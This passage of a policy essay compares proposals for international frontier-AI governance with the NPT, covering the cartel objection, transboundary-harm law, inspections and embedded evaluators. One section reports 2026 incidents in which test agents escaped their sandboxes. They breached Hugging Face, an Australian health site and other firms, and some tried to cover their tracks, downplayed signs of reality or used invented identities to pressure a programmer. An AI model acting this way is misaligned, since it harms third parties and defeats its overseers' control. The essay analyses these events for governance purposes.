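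| Superintelligence Strategy (2025) | Voluntary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Asilomar process (2026) | Voluntary | Absent | Absent | Absent | Voluntary | Absent |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Chips for Peace counts as binding on safety because a state that broke its commitment would risk expulsion, even though the detailed international standards would not apply to it directly. Certification counts as binding on shared decisions because non-frontier states would have seats on the organisation's board. But Trager and colleagues would consider giving the most advanced AI states a greater say, much as the IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

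Belfield's entry under shared decisions is based on one technical option, which he calls multiparty control. A group of chips could start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. He proposes this to make smuggled chips useless. If the United States accepted the same control on its own chips, and other governments held some of the keys, those governments could veto an American training run. No other measure in the five proposals would give them as much power, but Belfield does not say who the parties would be.

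Every entry in two of the columns is "absent", because no proposal limits how fast the leading states may advance or requires them ever to give up national control. None includes even a weak promise to negotiate about it, like the one in Article VI of the NPT. By contrast, every proposal except the Asilomar process has a counterpart to the NPT's rule that suppliers must attach conditions to their exports. The proposals also include international inspection, as the NPT does, but make it optional wherever it would reach a frontier laboratory.

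Three of the proposals would apply their safety standards to American laboratories as well as to any that Brazil or India might build. In this respect they are more even-handed than the NPT, which sets no standards for the nuclear-weapon states' arsenals.

These AI proposals omit a counterpart to Article VI because they mostly treat frontier AI as worth having, and Belfield's agency would have the task of promoting it. In 1968, by contrast, governments could at least agree in public that the world would be better off without nuclear weapons. O'Keefe notes that advanced chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium does. Some schemes set stricter terms for the leaders, including both the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as well as various plans for joint development, one of which Belfield sets out in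 the same paper.

Even the binding duties would be hard to enforce against a leading AI state. Expulsion from Chips for Peace would cut a state off from frontier hardware and software. That is a serious threat to a country that imports both, but less of one to the United States, which designs most of the chips and hosts most of the companies. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold what American firms need, but Belfield doubts that East Asian allies would defy a country they rely on for defence against China. The import ban in the certification scheme looks easier to use, since American AI companies want foreign customers and a large market such as the European Union could turn them away on its own.

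### The cartel objection

Critics call the NPT a cartel of nuclear powers, in which countries that already have a valuable technology agree to keep it from everyone else and justify this as a safety measure. The same criticism easily applies to an AI tier whose members owe nothing to the states outside it. Members of an ordinary cartel also restrict their own output, but under these five proposals the leaders could keep improving their models without limit, so a state that kept its promise to abstain might fall further behind every year.

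Most proponents see the problem, though they describe it in milder language. Belfield accepts that critics may call the Secure Chips Agreement arrogant and say it creates an "unfair divide", as they have said of the NPT. He expects large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it if they lack effective regulation. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole world market, have support from both parties and will continue in any case. His agreement would at least give a state that is now cut off a way to regain access to chips, by accepting rules and proving that it follows them.

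That is a good argument for preferring the agreement to export controls imposed by Washington alone, but it doesn't show that the agreement would be fair. The existing members would write the entrance test, and Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin as a group of American allies without China. His assumption of continuity also looks weaker now that a new administration has withdrawn the Diffusion Rule, ending its worldwide system of tiers within months, although controls on China remained.

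O'Keefe answers the objection by proposing benefit-sharing, which would compensate other states for the costs of regulation and nonproliferation, and which those states would help design from the start. He acknowledges that some in the Global South think similar programmes, such as the IAEA's, have fallen short, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. His proposal addresses the objection more directly than Belfield's reply does, provided that the benefits arrive, since the benefits promised from peaceful nuclear explosions never did.

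Trager and colleagues propose common rules that would give every state some protection from dangerous AI built elsewhere, and non-frontier states would sit on the board that approves the standards. They defend giving powerful states extra influence because those states might otherwise stay out. They also accept that a small group of countries might have to start the scheme alone, but warn that a club of like-minded states would have less legitimacy with everyone else. Shaw and colleagues similarly say their own process would repeat old inequalities if Western governments and rich companies dominated it.

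Hendrycks and colleagues can reply, persuasively, that keeping chips from terrorists harms only terrorists. The argument is less persuasive when applied to the "small pariah states" they put in the same category, because someone has to decide which states those are. They would build their licensing system on existing bodies such as the US Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security.

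Other critics would keep a tier of frontier states but place no duties on it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States should restrict its adversaries' access to AI, help its own and allied industries, and move as fast as possible. They think a treaty would hold America back more than China, because American courts and agencies would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements.

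Their argument is about rivals, and it gives a country such as Kenya or Indonesia, which threatens no one, little reason to go without the technology. Such a country might still comply under pressure, as many did with the NPT. But the United States would then have to keep up that pressure itself and persuade every other supplier of chips and models not to make a better offer.

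## Why would other states have a claim on how frontier laboratories are run?

Kenya and Indonesia have no frontier laboratories, but an accident at an American or Chinese one could hurt them. That gives them an interest in how those laboratories operate, whether or not anyone asks them to abstain from building their own. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people who had no part in the decision.

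### Who gains from speed and who bears the risk

A frontier state gains profits, taxes and military advantage when its developers move fast, but if one of their models caused a disaster, much of the damage could fall on other countries. The state will therefore tend to accept more risk than the world as a whole would choose.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hurried training run would bring the world benefits worth 100 and an expected harm of 500 (say, a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that does 50,000 in harm). The host state captures 40 per cent of the benefit and bears 5 per cent of the harm. It gains 40 and has an expected loss of 25, so it goes ahead, although the world as a whole has an expected net loss of 400.

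Now suppose a safety measure would cost the host state 30 and cut the expected harm to 50.

| | Frontier state | Other states | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safety measure | 40 − 25 = 15 | 60 − 475 = −415 | −400 |
| With the safety measure | 40 − 2.5 − 30 = 7.5 | 60 − 47.5 = 12.5 | 20 |

The measure would turn the world's loss into a gain, but the state does better without it. In general the state goes ahead whenever

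bB > hH

where B is the total benefit, H is the total expected harm, and b and h are the state's shares of each. In the example b is eight times h, so the state would tolerate an expected harm of up to eight times the benefit. If the two shares were equal, its choice would match the world's.

Nobody knows the real shares. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people but about a quarter of its economic output, so its share of the harm from a global disaster depends on whether one counts lives or money. If it bore 25 per cent of the harm in the example, it would lose 125 and refuse the run. But it would still accept runs with a total expected harm of up to 160, when the limit for the world should be 100, so a smaller distortion would remain.

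Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that waits may lose its share of the benefit to a rival and still face the risk the rival creates. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" on safety.

### Models that left their tests in 2026

Until 2026 this argument rested mostly on hypothetical accidents. That year several developers found that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

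The most serious known case began at OpenAI, and its main victim was Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. The model was taking a test called ExploitGym, in which it had to attack software to retrieve hidden answers. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to measure what the model could do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

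Agents (copies of a model that work through a task by themselves) got stuck on these tasks and left notes for one another in a software store on OpenAI's network. They used flaws in the store to reach the internet, where they looked for the answers. On 9 July one of them broke into a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. Two days later they used previously unknown flaws to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then took some private data. There were roughly 700 agents, according to Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 700-strong swarm, tried to cover tracks*.

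Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not come forward until five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents stole credentials from servers in four regions, but OpenAI does not name the countries.

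OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but had not switched it on for these tests. It calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI paused some training afterwards, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) was still on hold in late August.

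The clearest cross-border case became public in September, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 July, while The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* dates it to June and adds that the agent reached non-public data. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The company said it had notified officials after discovering the activity, but Albanese complained that it took too long.

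After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), does not name the organisations or their countries. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed within about an hour, and then used stolen credentials to get into a security company. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

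In July Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty set-up. In September it added a fourth incident, from January, and withdrew that milder explanation. It now thinks the models played down evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model generally kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's testing before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious.

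Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May, during a test by Irregular, the contractor that had also run Anthropic's. In *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, Kerns (2026) reports that the models took no information but does not say where the companies were.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, and it found no resulting harm.

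The damage in all these cases was small, and the models were running without their usual safeguards, so the cases are better evidence that harm can travel than of how large it might be. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, but he has little commercial reason to make it, since he concluded that his own company should slow down.

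### The duty to prevent harm across borders

International law already has a rule for harm of this kind. Under the no-harm rule, a state must take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in other states. The rule goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur dioxide damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state may permit such a use of its territory if the injury is serious and established by "clear and convincing evidence". They held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter, and they set operating rules for the plant, including limits on its emissions.

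In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, finished a set of articles on preventing transboundary harm. They apply to lawful activities that carry either a low probability of disastrous harm or a high probability of lesser harm. Under the articles, the state where the activity takes place must authorise it in advance, assess the risk, notify the states likely to be affected and consult them on prevention. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, but lawyers treat parts of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

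The International Court of Justice applied similar duties in the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult Argentina first, but that Argentina had not proved any harmful pollution. It declined to order the working mill to close. It also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when an industrial project risks significant harm across a border.

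In July 2025 the Court extended this reasoning to greenhouse gases in an advisory opinion on climate change. It held unanimously that states must use due diligence to protect the climate system, which includes regulating private companies. The opinion applies the rule to emissions that come from every country and mix in the air, whereas the smelter case involved one source and one valley.

No court has applied the rule to AI, and the Commission's articles cover only harm that arises through "physical consequences". They would clearly cover a model that helped someone release a pathogen, but might not cover one that copied a database. An older, broader principle may cover some of the harm they leave out. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate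 other states' rights. Governments disagree about whether this principle binds them in cyberspace, and Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet support such a rule.

The nuclear record suggests that such claims are hard to enforce. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over fallout from its atmospheric tests in the Pacific, and the International Court of Justice told France to avoid further fallout on their territory while the case was pending. France kept testing. It later announced that it would move its tests underground, and in 1974 the Court dropped the case without deciding whether the fallout had been unlawful.

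### How much care is enough

The no-harm rule requires a state to exercise due diligence, meaning the care one can reasonably expect of a government given the size of the risk and what that government knows. A state that licensed its laboratories, checked their precautions and enforced its rules could satisfy this duty even if a model then caused serious damage abroad.

This is hard to apply to a disaster that is unlikely and has never happened. Regulators can estimate how often chemical plants explode from past explosions, but frontier AI has no such record, and informed people's estimates of the risk differ enormously. The law sets no figure below which a risk of catastrophe becomes acceptable. It does consider what a government could have foreseen, which makes the incidents more important than their modest damage suggests. Before July 2026, Washington could have said that it had no reason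 to expect a model to escape from a test and attack a third party, but that would be hard to say now that the developers have published detailed accounts of it happening.

Private ownership is only a partial obstacle to such a claim. The United States is not automatically responsible for what OpenAI does, but it is responsible for its own failure to supervise OpenAI, and in *Pulp Mills* the Court expected governments to monitor private operators. American supervision currently appears thin. The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish its account in such detail or let outside researchers investigate. In Huxiu's *OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* (2026), the Chinese lawyer You Yunting argues that Chinese law would clearly hold the AI's operator liable, whereas American law leaves the matter to future lawsuits. You Yunting also thinks a Chinese regulator could have fined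 OpenAI for lowering its safeguards and reporting late. This is one lawyer's view, and it does not establish how strictly China would treat a national champion.

The duty also falls on the state where the activity takes place. AISI tested American models in Britain, so Britain would have had to answer for any harm the test caused abroad. A rule that bound only the frontier states would not cover such cases.

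### Objections to the claim

Other states also gain from frontier AI, and they might lose if its makers slowed down. They are already heavy users. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports that Chinese models handle about two-thirds of the traffic from the Global South on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In the invented example, other states received 60 of the 100 units of benefit. This gives them a good reason not to demand a ban, but a weaker reason to accept careless testing, since with the safety measure they kept the same 60 units and bore a tenth of the harm. The example leaves out any delay the measure might cause, which could be a real loss for a country waiting for a new medicine.

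Causation is a more serious difficulty. Hugging Face detected the attack but could not tell whose agents were behind it. Two of the organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic's own first search missed one of the four incidents. A foreign government seeking compensation would usually depend on the developer's records, and might never prove its case by the standard of the Trail arbitration. In *Corfu Channel* the Court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the place where the evidence was. But the American government may not have access to an American laboratory's logs either.

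This difficulty mainly weakens the case for compensation after the event. Uruguay broke its duty to inform Argentina even though nobody had proved any pollution, and a duty to report AI incidents could likewise apply without proof of harm. Albanese's complaint about delay was also about notification. The United States and China have so far arranged something much narrower. Yang describes a proposed channel for serious AI incidents that is, for now, an open line between the American treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier. Because that line connects only those two governments, it would not have helped Australia.

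A state's right to expect safe conduct from its neighbour doesn't entitle it to a share of control. Under the Commission's articles, the state of origin must consult its neighbours and take their interests into account, but it may still go ahead if they can't agree. The United States won operating rules for the Trail smelter without acquiring any part of it. By the same reasoning, other states could ask frontier laboratories to meet safety standards, and perhaps to accept inspections to verify compliance, but they would need a different argument for votes on what the laboratories build.

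In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) draws the line in a similar place. He bases his proposal on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks large enough to endanger the whole system and left other banks to national regulators. Binding rules would cover only loss of control and the misuse of AI to cause biological, cyber or military harm, and would apply only to highly capable systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. States would decide everything else for themselves. However, the threshold would exclude smaller models, which can also break into foreign computers when their safeguards are off.

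If frontier states already owe everyone reasonable care, they can't fairly offer it in exchange for other states' agreeing not to develop frontier AI. In the Trail Smelter dispute, Canada did not require American farmers to give up smelting before it dealt with the fumes. A non-frontier state could regard safety standards as something it is already owed and still ask what it would receive for abstaining. The frontier states' best reply is that the existing duty is vague and no court is likely to enforce it against them, so a treaty would give other states definite standards that they now lack.

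## What standards and inspections would frontier states have to accept at home?

Other states would gain little from specific safety standards unless someone could check that American and Chinese laboratories met them. The nuclear regime offers little guidance on such checks because its inspectors spend almost all their time in countries that have no nuclear weapons.

### Inspection by invitation

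During the NPT negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other countries with growing nuclear industries complained that inspectors would disrupt their plants and might take commercial secrets, while their American and British competitors would be exempt from safeguards. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson tried to reassure them by offering to open all American nuclear activities to IAEA inspection, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer within days. The British agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980. France followed in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1989.

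Under these voluntary-offer agreements, the state lists the facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency picks from the list. The state can later remove a facility. The United States listed more than 200, but the agency has never had the money or much reason to visit more than a few. In recent years it has inspected roughly a dozen facilities in the five countries combined, out of more than 700 under safeguards worldwide.

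This makes sense, because safeguards exist to catch a country secretly making a bomb, and the five already have bombs. Inspecting an American reactor mainly shows other countries that their competitors carry some of the same burden.

For AI, the same reasoning supports focusing inspections on the frontier states. The models that broke out of their tests in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a state that has promised not to build such models has none to lose control of. If an AI treaty copied the voluntary offers, its inspectors would work mostly in the states where the danger was lowest.

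The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a better precedent because it gives no state a privileged status. Inspectors visit declared plants in the United States and China as they do elsewhere, and a state that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice. But no state has demanded one, and in 1998 Congress gave the president the power to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

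### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty whose inspections would fall most heavily on the leading developers. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit to which two of them belong, had suggested the idea in *Time* a year earlier. Development could continue until AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable, so governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is today could still sign the treaty.

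The treaty would cover any model trained with more than a threshold amount of compute, ideally including military models, which the 2023 certification scheme left out. The institutes would set the threshold and revise it as algorithms improved. Scholefield and colleagues give no figure, but the proposals they review range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A threshold near the bottom of that range would cover developers in many countries, whereas a much higher one would limit inspection to the few developers that can afford frontier training.

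A safety institute or another public body would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development. The testers would see at least some of the model's inner workings, which can include its weights, and would try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The institutes could also demand a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk stays below a stated level. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep a reactor's chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year.

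Accredited private firms would audit AI developers, checking how well they protect model weights from theft and how they assess risks. The auditors would also examine safety culture, a nuclear industry term for whether an organisation puts safety ahead of its other aims. The IAEA assesses safety culture at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing staff. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used, which would make a large training run harder to hide.

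If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, development would pause. The paper's abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but the detailed provisions make member states responsible for enforcing a pause. If the institutes objected to an American model, the American government would have to enforce the pause, and the proposal contains no penalty for a government that declined.

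The test for a pause also has a gap. The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model is safe enough, but the duty to pause arises only when they determine that it is not. Many models would probably fall between these two findings, because the available tests cannot settle the matter. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AISI as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless, while one that scores well is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about viruses very well and still be unable to help a novice make one. A treaty would have to specify what happens to models that fall between the two findings, and a frontier state would presumably want their development to continue.

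It is also unclear how independent the testers would be. The paper cites research suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models built in its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. Brazil, for example, would then rely on an American body's judgement of American models. China had no official national institute when the paper appeared, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they don't require it.

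### What inspectors could check

Data centres are the easiest part to monitor. A large one shows up in satellite and infrared images and in its electricity use, and customs and financial records help trace its chips. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible verification method, followed by remote sensing, then on-site inspections. Controls built into the chips come last because they need more research and might require owners to refit or replace existing hardware.

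Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Belfield would have companies notify their government before a frontier training run, and later submit a safety case and perhaps wait for approval. To catch undeclared runs, auditors could send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Inspectors could then visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the number of chips matched the reports.

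None of this would reveal whether a declared run was safe. To judge that, inspectors would need test results, incident logs and records of how the company supervises its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, no test of the model would have revealed OpenAI's failure to switch on its monitoring software, but an inspector with access to the company's records might have.

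The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb would need, and its inspectors check that no such amount is missing. Frontier AI has no comparable measure of danger. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardised claims about safety that an auditor could prove or disprove. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on published tests simply because its training taught it to. Until that changes, inspectors could verify facts such as the size of a training run or whether a monitor was on, but they would have to use their own judgement about whether a model was safe enough.

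The technology for checking training runs is also unfinished. In 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that the US government and industry form a consortium to build it, with test sites for hardware, prize competitions and one data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. It also wanted American and Chinese officials to use their existing talks on AI to prepare verification measures. Because such a data centre is still only a recommendation, a treaty signed now would probably have to start with cruder methods.

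Even with a perfect method, inspections might spread technical secrets, a worry Trager and colleagues raised. A record of a model's weaknesses would also help an attacker. Arms control agreements have dealt with this by limiting what inspectors see. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both teams watched the gates and checked what came out, but had no right to roam the plants. Belfield's challenges to random chips take a similar approach. Safety records are harder to inspect this way, because the details that explain why a model is dangerous are often the ones its developer most wants to hide.

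Security at AI companies is also weak. Belfield noted in 2024 that none had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee. Any treaty that gave more people access to a laboratory would need to improve its security first.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like that of employees or close to it, already work inside American AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran an early trial of this arrangement in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

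In October Anthropic went further, as it had promised after the summer's incidents. Six METR employees now work in its offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the arrangement as a substitute for full publication. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its safety information would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

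The October terms strengthened METR's rights by removing Anthropic's veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company under earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review, although it removed nothing. Anthropic can still require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

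OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. Two months later, the company announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a specific task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

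The other two have published their terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of the company's own tests for deception and similar faults. The table compares both studies with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

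| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access like that of the company's own risk assessors | METR publishes its findings and Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require it in preset categories, which it interprets itself |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports, but nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
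| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that is internal only | One report, with no results about internal-only models | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce rejects the label "employee-like", and it can't publish what it learns about internal-only models, although such a model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an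 employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

On 5 November, METR published an assessment, conducted under Anthropic's more generous terms, of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

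METR nevertheless disagreed publicly with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider without access could hardly have reached that conclusion, and under the earlier terms Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing it. Readers still cannot check much of the reasoning for themselves.

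### From company guests to treaty inspectors

Secrecy alone does not disqualify these arrangements as a model, because the IAEA also keeps most of what it learns confidential and gives governments mainly its conclusions. But the IAEA reaches its own findings and decides how to report them, whereas Anthropic decides which of METR's evidence is too sensitive to publish.

The evaluators are also there because the companies invited them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and too close to the industry. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's October terms, published after Gyges wrote, improved METR's right to publish, but Anthropic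 can still revoke METR's authority. Anthropic likens its evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

Legislation could supply that authority. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators and outside auditing among five principles for a law on frontier AI, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence already contains a voluntary pledge to work with independent evaluators. A law would require American companies to give evaluators access, but it would not by itself let Australia or Kenya see the results.

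No foreign government takes part in the embedded programmes. Britain's AISI tests American models, but with their developers' cooperation. A Chinese inspector at Anthropic would be far harder to accept, because the information the company withheld from METR's readers is what a rival laboratory would most want. The same would be true of an American inspector in a Chinese laboratory. Inspectors from non-frontier states, working for an international body, might be less threatening, although either government could suspect them of passing on what they saw. Votkinsk suggests that foreign inspectors could count chips and check declared training runs from outside, while evaluators whom both sides trust examine the safety records. Few organisations could currently do the evaluators' work in both countries.

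Finally, nobody outside the companies' own governments could order them to stop. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the board's safety committee. METR can publish a warning, but neither group can halt a training run. The IAEA can't shut down a reactor either, but its board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. That would do little against a frontier state, because the United States and China can both veto the Council's decisions.

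## Could the leaders' pace be limited in exchange for others' abstention?

Even if inspectors found every American and Chinese laboratory safe, a country that had promised to abstain could still fall further behind each year. None of the five proposals compared earlier prevents this, because none limits how fast the leaders may advance. Under a freeze or a pace limit, the leading states would stop or slow down in exchange for other states' abstention. India and Sweden sought a similar package deal during the NPT negotiations.

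The leading states would also need the others to keep their promise to abstain. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A country that could plausibly become the next frontier state can therefore bargain with its abstention, but most countries are not in that position.

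### Freezes, rate limits and ratios

A freeze holds everyone at or below a fixed level. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of US and Soviet launchers for strategic ballistic missiles, leaving the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States with 1,054. The agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides put more on each missile and their arsenals kept growing.

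A rate limit lets development continue, but more slowly. Nuclear test bans work roughly this way, because designers improve warheads by testing them. The 1963 ban left out underground tests, which were hard to detect, and the two superpowers then carried out more tests underground than they had in the open. In 1974 they agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, which made it harder to develop very large warheads. A similar rule for AI might cap the share of a company's chips used to build better models.

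A ratio fixes the parties' strength relative to one another. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleship tonnage in a 5:5:3 ratio, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and the parties scrapped dozens of ships. The navies then competed by building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

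Each time, the rivalry moved to whatever the treaty had not counted. In AI it would probably move to algorithms.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposed text for an AI freeze includes restrictions on algorithms as well as compute. Scher and colleagues wrote it at MIRI, a Californian non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think building superintelligence with current methods would probably lead to human extinction.

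Under their draft, each state would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, including its own government's. It would also ban anyone from giving an existing model more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

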